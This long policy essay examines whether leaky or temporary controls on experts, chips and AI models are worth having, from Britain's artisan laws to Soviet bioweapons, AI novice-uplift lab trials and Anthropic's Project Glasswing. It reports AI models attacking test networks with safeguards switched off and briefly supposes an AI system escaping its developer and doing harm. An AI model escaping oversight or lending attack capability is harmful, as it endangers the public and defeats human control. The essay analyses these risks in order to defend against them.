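Britain spent more than a century trying to keep industrial skill in the country. A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign countries. An artisan abroad who ignored an official order to return could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. In 1750 Parliament raised the fine for recruiters to £500 for each worker, then a large sum. It also banned exports of tools and machines for making wool and silk textiles, and extended the ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and later to models and plans.

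The government had few officials to enforce these laws. Customs officers could search a ship, but smugglers took machines apart and sent the pieces separately under false descriptions. An artisan was even harder to stop, since he could tell the port officers that he was a farmer. Prosecutors depended heavily on manufacturers and informers to report offenders.

Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, then left England in 1789 without any drawings. In Rhode Island he found a merchant, Moses Brown, who had bought copies of Arkwright's machines but could not get them to work. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 Brown's firm had the first successful water-powered cotton mill in the United States. The case illustrates tacit knowledge, because Brown already had the equipment and lacked only someone who knew how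 to run it.

Other emigrants went to the Continent. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son later ran one of Europe's largest engineering works. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy judged that the laws largely failed to stop the outflow. They probably delayed it. Slater's mill opened about twenty years after Arkwright's first, but the Americans had fought a war in between and could buy British cloth cheaply, so nobody can say how much of the gap the ban caused.

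Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but restricted machinery exports, allowing some under licence, until 1843. In between, a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that his employer could not legally ship there. British machine makers complained that the export restrictions were creating foreign competitors, while textile manufacturers defended the restrictions because they kept the best equipment from their own foreign competitors.

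### Zippe rebuilds a centrifuge

One well-placed expert can sometimes supply what a research group is missing. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated isotopes with a centrifuge in 1934, but the American wartime project abandoned the method because the machines kept breaking down. In the Soviet Union, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on a much simpler machine. According to Wood and colleagues, he contributed a reliable bearing that combined a pivot with a magnet.

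The Soviet authorities released him in the summer of 1956, and American intelligence agents soon found him. He briefed the Atomic Energy Commission in Washington early in 1957. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the machine in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia, as the National Security Archive describes. The fifteen engineers at Union Carbide could then start from his results.

Zippe brought knowledge of centrifuge design that they lacked to people who already had vacuum pumps, machinists and decades of experience with rotors. He might have achieved far less in a country without these. His work also put what he knew into drawings and test results that other engineers could use without him. It influenced the centrifuges that Urenco later built, whose designs A. Q. Khan copied. The Soviet Union could have prevented this only by holding Zippe permanently or until the design was obsolete,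 and engineers were still using descendants of it half a century later.

### Biological weapons that did not work

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that money, equipment and trained scientists are not enough to make a biological weapon. The people involved also have to share what they know, and secret organisations are bad at this.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people over two decades. After an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, it moved production of an anthrax weapon to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The new plant had written instructions and help from experienced staff, but still needed several years to make the weapon. Officials compartmentalised the work for security, so scientists with related problems often could not compare notes. The programme eventually succeeded, so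 it is evidence that gaps in expertise can cause delay and expense without preventing a weapon from being made.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed completely at biological weapons, although it had hundreds of millions of dollars and members with scientific degrees. In 1990 it sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin and harmed nobody. In 1993 it spread anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained only of the smell. Scientists later found that the cult had used a vaccine strain that does not cause disease. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the cult's failures to its secrecy and its habit of choosing people for loyalty. But the cult also either chose the wrong strain by mistake or failed to get the right one, and another group might avoid that.

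Ouagrham-Gormley's argument holds better for more ambitious weapons, but simpler attacks have worked. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed no one.

### Paying Soviet scientists to stay at home

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their salaries or found that inflation had made them worthless. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire these scientists. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The US Department of Energy ran similar programmes.

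Few of these scientists seem to have gone abroad to build weapons. Physics Today asked where new nuclear states found their staff if not among unemployed Soviet designers. They probably trained most of their own. There were exceptions, however. For example, the IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign specialist who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme had worked on explosives in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

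It is hard to know how many scientists stayed because of the payments, since many would have stayed with their families anyway. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists with relevant skills. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. That is encouraging, but the survey measured only what people said they would do, and scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been friendlier to the West.

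The money also reached people it was not meant for. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a sample of the Energy Department's projects and found that more than half of the people paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes used the money to recruit young scientists, who had been children when the Soviet Union fell. Still, the programmes had an advantage over Britain's emigration laws, because a scientist with a decent income at home has less reason to evade the rules.

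### Can AI supply the missing skill?

An AI model could make all these restrictions less important if it could coach a beginner as an expert does. Models look capable of this on written tests. METR (2026), an institute that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that, on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices using AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9).

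*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 beginners for a test in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and the other 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' usual safety filters for dangerous questions were off.

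The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

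| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 per cent (4 people) | 6.6 per cent (5 people) |
| Forecast for the core tasks before the trial | 27 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7 per cent | 62.5 per cent |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore afterwards combined the results from all the tasks. This estimate suggests that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered it somewhat or more than doubled it. The group with AI also got further on average,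 even when they did not finish.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. That would fit the idea that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. But researchers from the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice.

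In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments and a suitable method before doing any delicate work by hand. According to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), only 29 of the 77 people with AI got both right. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people reached the manual work with the right materials, which made that work look much harder. The 41 per cent may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with. Even so, many participants failed at choosing the fragments and method, a problem that a better model could solve.

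Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models. Scores on written tests keep rising, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the test questions are no longer very informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest ones.

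Models still seem weak at deciding what to do next in an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real experiments up to a point where the laboratory made a decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for the right next step. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a beginner would rarely know which one to give.

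An attacker may not need expert judgment. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They say the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, and point to teenagers who do genetic engineering in school competitions. However, those teenagers usually have teachers and a working laboratory.

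The trial gives some support to each side. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, which experts had expected to be hard. Yet about 93 per cent of them failed to complete the full sequence, even in a stocked laboratory with the work already divided into steps. The five who succeeded are a reason for caution, because a group that can recruit and train twenty people needs only one or two of them to succeed.

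### Limits on chip and AI staff

The American chip controls of October 2022 cover people as well as machines. US citizens and permanent residents need a licence to help develop or make advanced chips at factories in China, even if the work involves no American goods. Within days, American equipment makers were pulling their engineers out of Chinese plants. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. In 2023 BIS exempted people who work for companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese firms.

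Losing a service engineer matters for as long as the machines need servicing, but losing an executive who has spent fifteen years in Shanghai matters less, because he has already taught his colleagues much of what he knows. An executive can also change his nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, and by 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese. It is hard to tell how much the rule on people added, because the United States restricted chipmaking equipment on the same day.

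China restricts its own experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. According to Reuters, Huawei kept some of its chip engineers on site during the working week and limited their use of phones. These measures are easier to enforce than Britain's emigration laws were, because a modern state can check passports against a list at every airport. They do not stop engineers from sharing what they know with foreign visitors or over the internet, though long-distance advice is a poor substitute for working together.

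Such limits can also drive talent away. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of being a communist. It then stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

The United States and China now depend on some of the same researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States. Chinese researchers working in the United States have good reason to stay if they expect to lose their passports when they go home, but good reason to leave if they expect to be treated as Qian was.

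## When a leaky or temporary control is still worth having

Controls on experts, chips, chemicals and secrets all leak, and most weaken over time. They can still be worth having, because some of their benefits survive a lot of leakage. Other benefits disappear as soon as one determined buyer gets through.

### Five possible benefits

The most obvious benefit is delay. A control that raises costs postpones the day an actor can afford a capability, though perhaps only by months when costs fall as fast as they do in AI. Delay is valuable if somebody uses the time to build a defence, or if the danger may pass by itself. Libya's centrifuge plant was still not working when Gaddafi agreed to give it up, so the delay there lasted long enough for politics to change.

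A control may also reduce the number of actors who ever acquire the capability, since most who cannot buy an input will never make it themselves. How much this helps depends on which actors it stops. A chip rule that stops universities and small companies but not a hostile army hardly reduces the danger. The benefit also disappears if one successful actor passes the capability to others, as Khan did with centrifuges and as developers of open-weight models do every few months.

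Even actors who get past a control usually pay more for each attempt. The extra cost matters most to someone who needs a steady supply, like the methamphetamine producers of 1995, and least to a terrorist who needs a single batch. It also achieves little if the attacker has a cheaper way to do similar harm.

A control can reveal who is trying to get an input even when it fails to stop them. Buyers have to apply for licences, invent cover stories or approach smugglers, and any of these can give them away. This works only if the buyer must deal with somebody who will report a suspicious request, and if officials have enough staff to follow it up. A DNA supplier can report an order, for example, but nobody else sees what a person does with an AI model on a home computer.

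The final benefit is bargaining power. A government that controls an input can offer access in exchange for inspections or other concessions. This works only if the other side wants the input, lacks a good alternative and believes the offer will last. The American offer of H200 chips to China met the second and third conditions poorly.

These aims can conflict. A total ban on chips causes more delay than renting them to Chinese companies abroad, but it gives up the information and leverage that renting provides. A government that has not decided which benefit it wants will struggle to tell whether its control is working.

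### The same leak with different results

Leaks in a control matter far more for harms that a single actor can cause than for harms that need scale, such as those that depend on running millions of AI workers in a war economy. A small group that releases a contagious pathogen could cause a disaster, because the pathogen spreads by itself.

Suppose a control stops nine purchases in ten. Twenty groups want an ingredient for a weapon, each tries once, and any group that gets the ingredient can carry out its attack. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

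1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

With the control, a catastrophe is very likely rather than certain. To bring the risk below 10 per cent, the government would have to stop about 199 purchases in 200.

If a rival state orders a million AI chips and the control again stops nine in ten, the state receives 100,000. That is enough to train strong models, but only a tenth of the computing power it wanted. If the aim was to limit how many AI systems the rival could run at once, the control has mostly worked. But the same 100,000 chips could equip 12,500 groups that needed only eight each.

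The calculation for the weapon is too pessimistic in one respect, because a group that gets the ingredient may not know how to use it. If each group that gets the ingredient has a 5 per cent chance of making a working weapon, the overall risk is about 10 per cent with the control and 64 per cent without it. A leaky control is therefore worth much more when people who get past it still face other obstacles, such as the need for laboratory skills, which most beginners lacked in the 2025 trial. The control loses value if AI removes those obstacles.

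The calculation is also too optimistic, because it includes only one attempt per group. A group with a one in ten chance per attempt has a 65 per cent chance of success after ten attempts, unless an early refusal leads to an investigation.

### Ten months without a defence

Toner calls the time lag between the best AI models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. How much the buffer helps depends on how long the preparation takes and when it starts.

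Suppose a defence takes 18 months to build, counting from the first warning of a dangerous capability, and the capability becomes widely available after 8. If work on the defence starts at once, society is exposed for 10 months. In general,

months exposed = start of work + time to build the defence − date of wide availability

The table shows what happens if a control delays wide availability by five months.

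| Case | Work on defence starts | Defence ready | Capability widely available | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control, work starts at once | Month 0 | Month 18 | Month 8 | 10 |
| Control, work starts at once | Month 0 | Month 18 | Month 13 | 5 |
| No control, work waits until the threat spreads | Month 8 | Month 26 | Month 8 | 18 |
| Control, work waits until the threat spreads | Month 13 | Month 31 | Month 13 | 18 |
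| Control, work starts five months late | Month 5 | Month 23 | Month 13 | 10 |

The control halves the exposure if defenders start at once. If they wait for the threat to spread, the control only delays the 18 dangerous months. In the last row, the control makes officials feel safe enough to start five months late, which cancels the benefit. Any longer wait would leave society worse off than with no control.

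Defences usually arrive gradually, which makes a prompt start even more valuable. If defenders protect an equal share of targets each month, 56 per cent are unprotected at month 8 but only 28 per cent at month 13. The control then reduces total exposure, measured by adding up the unprotected share over the following months, by three-quarters instead of half. This assumes that all targets matter equally. The improvement will be smaller if defenders leave hospitals and power stations until last.

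An extra five months matters less if the defence is very slow. If the defence took five years, the control would cut exposure from 52 months to 47. A short delay is most useful when defenders would nearly finish in time without it.

Earlier warning would help as much as a control. If officials had learned of the capability five months sooner and acted, they would also have cut the exposure to five months, without restricting anybody. Toner recommends both better forecasting and limited efforts to delay the spread. She cites AI companies' trials of how much their models help people develop biological weapons as a useful source of warning.

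The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that faster progress by open models is leaving defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of cyberattack.

### Deny access or prepare for it

Hendrycks and colleagues caution against relying on preparation, because some defences may never be ready. They would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but could cause only local harm, they consider the choice debatable.

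Hendrycks and colleagues put engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group. Many viruses still have no cure. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years or decades, because they cannot stop the plant or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall the Strategic Defense Initiative, an expensive and failed American attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against nuclear missiles.

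They do not expect perfect controls. They accept that locks built into chips would only reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They also think it implausible to protect AI models from a superpower's spies, and aim to stop terrorists and disaffected employees instead. Their plan relies on deterrence to restrain rival states, but they consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter.

Toner replies that terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, which soon becomes cheap. She would use the buffer before then to train infrastructure operators, build defensive software with the best models, stockpile protective equipment and develop drugs that work against many viruses. She offers this list as a sketch and says she is not an expert in these fields. She would also keep some restrictions, and she values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before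 an open equivalent appears.

The evidence on unpatched infrastructure is the strongest objection to Toner's argument. If an operator needs ten years to replace its software, a buffer of a few months will not protect it. But trying to deny the capability permanently will not protect it either if the capability spreads within a year or two. The operator would do better to disconnect the vulnerable system from the internet or prepare to run it by hand.

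Toner acknowledges that her approach may fail. If AI creates several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also notes that a new technique could suddenly end the buffer by making models already in circulation much better at hacking. Progress has already been faster than estimated. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February. By May, two models had exceeded that trend.

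She also excludes the danger that people lose control of an AI system. She argues that societies have long adapted to people who misuse tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. A system that escaped from its developer could also use frontier capabilities to do harm before any buffer had begun, whereas a terrorist has to wait for those capabilities to spread. Controls on the largest computing clusters may be more useful against that danger, since they affect the few organisations that could build such a system.

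Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton, object to nonproliferation more broadly. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the control could fail suddenly, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, with defences spread across many organisations.

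Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their operating systems and tested software automatically. Some of the testing tools, which anyone could download, found flaws on a scale no human could match. They argue that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

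This precedent is only partly reassuring. The older tools mostly found flaws and left experts to turn them into attacks, but the newest AI models can do much of that work too. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a frequently updated browser is much easier to defend than a power grid.

Their plan would protect chips, model weights and commercial AI services, so calling it a single chokepoint is a little unfair. But none of these protections stops an attacker who can download a capable open-weight model and run it on a few chips. To stop that attacker, a government would have to restrict open models as well. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to grow, and they ask where supporters of nonproliferation would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers.

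They are open to some restrictions. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and think limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. In practice, their position is close to Toner's.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between changing which AI capabilities exist or spread and reducing the harm from capabilities that have spread, and they propose doing both. To reduce the harm from attacks on infrastructure, for example, a government could improve intruder detection, help operators repair their software, and make sure hospitals have backup power, which helps whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open one or none at all.

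Bernardi and colleagues argue against relying only on denying access to a model, because its safeguards are easy to remove and it could be stolen. But they don't assume that societies will adapt in time. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people understood its dangers, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Some of the damage may be permanent. They therefore recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a new model while others prepare.

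Unlike Toner, they also apply adaptation to the loss of control, suggesting independent audits and human approval for important decisions. In their example, companies and governments gradually hand over more decisions to AI. These measures would probably help less if a system escaped suddenly.

Part of this disagreement is about which inputs to restrict. Toner includes DNA screening among her defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan count it as resilience, but screening restricts an input just as chip controls do. They find it more acceptable because it applies close to the harm and affects relatively few people, whereas restricting general AI models affects almost everyone who might use one.

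### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to what Toner had recommended. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 organisations access to the model, rather than selling it to the public, so that they could repair important software first.

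The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* lists Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation among the project's members, and reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for the model. Anthropic was restricting a finished product, but a model that finds software flaws is also an input to hacking.

The members used the time to fix flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued over five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the project as a success, but the members did ship these repairs.

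Open-source software was much harder to repair because its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company expected many more patches because maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and that period had not yet passed.

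By November the record was still poor. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 possible flaws of all severities in Anthropic's figures for open-source projects. Anthropic had published 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in early September.

At the recorded rate, maintainers would need about fifty years to fix the roughly 4,900 reported flaws that remained. The true number of repairs is probably higher. Anthropic says it probably misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them, and VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic listed as fixed. Even so, nothing suggests that repairs were keeping up with discoveries.

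Human labor had become the bottleneck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic began sending unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, and let others request scans and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. Curl may not be typical, but false alarms take time that maintainers need for real repairs.

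Comparable ability spread faster than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but at least one rival already had one. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on most tests of turning flaws into attacks, and that the public could already use it. Glasswing's head start over an attacker who could get around OpenAI's safeguards had lasted only weeks.

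Attackers who needed a model they could download had to wait longer. The leading open-weight model in October still seemed to be behind Mythos Preview, so defenders had at least six months. But most of that time came from the usual lag between closed and open models. If Anthropic had sold access to Mythos Preview in April, customers still could not have downloaded the weights, although competitors could have distilled the model more easily. The restriction therefore probably added little delay, and Glasswing helped more by getting defenders to start early.

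It is too soon to tell how many attacks this prevented. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But there would also be few attacks if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

The evidence from October was just as unclear. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert took reports of strained security teams as a sign that the system was working. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, which could be good or bad news depending on who found it first.

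In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models could break into a much better protected network, where AISI had not deliberately left a way in. They succeeded in every completed run.

A typical run with the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real companies with good security teams would be harder to attack. Still, if open models stay six or seven months behind, a model with this ability could be free to download by about mid-2027.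 Maintainers would then face a new threat before finishing many of the repairs from the last one, the kind of overlap that worries Toner.

### What a control costs

A control on a fixed capability becomes more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A licensing rule set at GPT-3's level would have covered all of them.

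Controls also deprive honest users of useful tools. Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 members in June, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. At most, about one in a thousand of them had access, and the rest had to defend their software with weaker models.

Somebody must also decide who gets access, which gives them power over everyone else. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and sensibly gave priority to organisations whose failure could harm very large numbers of people. But the first group included some of the world's richest technology companies, and a smaller competitor that Anthropic left out had no obvious way to appeal.

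Governments can also impose export controls abruptly, as the US government did in 2026 when it issued a directive suspending all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kapoor and Narayanan would demand an especially strong justification for a measure that acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that governments will keep such powers and apply them to later technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that governments should not wait for proof of harm when the first proof might be a pandemic. That is a good reason to grant emergency powers, but it does little to justify making them permanent.

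The least visible drawback of a control is that it can lead governments to neglect defences. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies, whereas resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies and businesses to work together. Restricting the companies that build the technology also feels fair. Politicians may therefore choose the control and postpone the harder work, as in the last row of the table. This is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposal, because a government that cannot organise defences will not become resilient by giving up controls.

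A government could reduce these drawbacks by giving each temporary control an end date and a list of defences to finish before then. For an AI model that finds software flaws, the list might include paying people to check reports for volunteer maintainers. The annual test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers would have shown officials when a control had stopped working. Officials would also need to check each year whether anyone had used the extra time to work on the defences.
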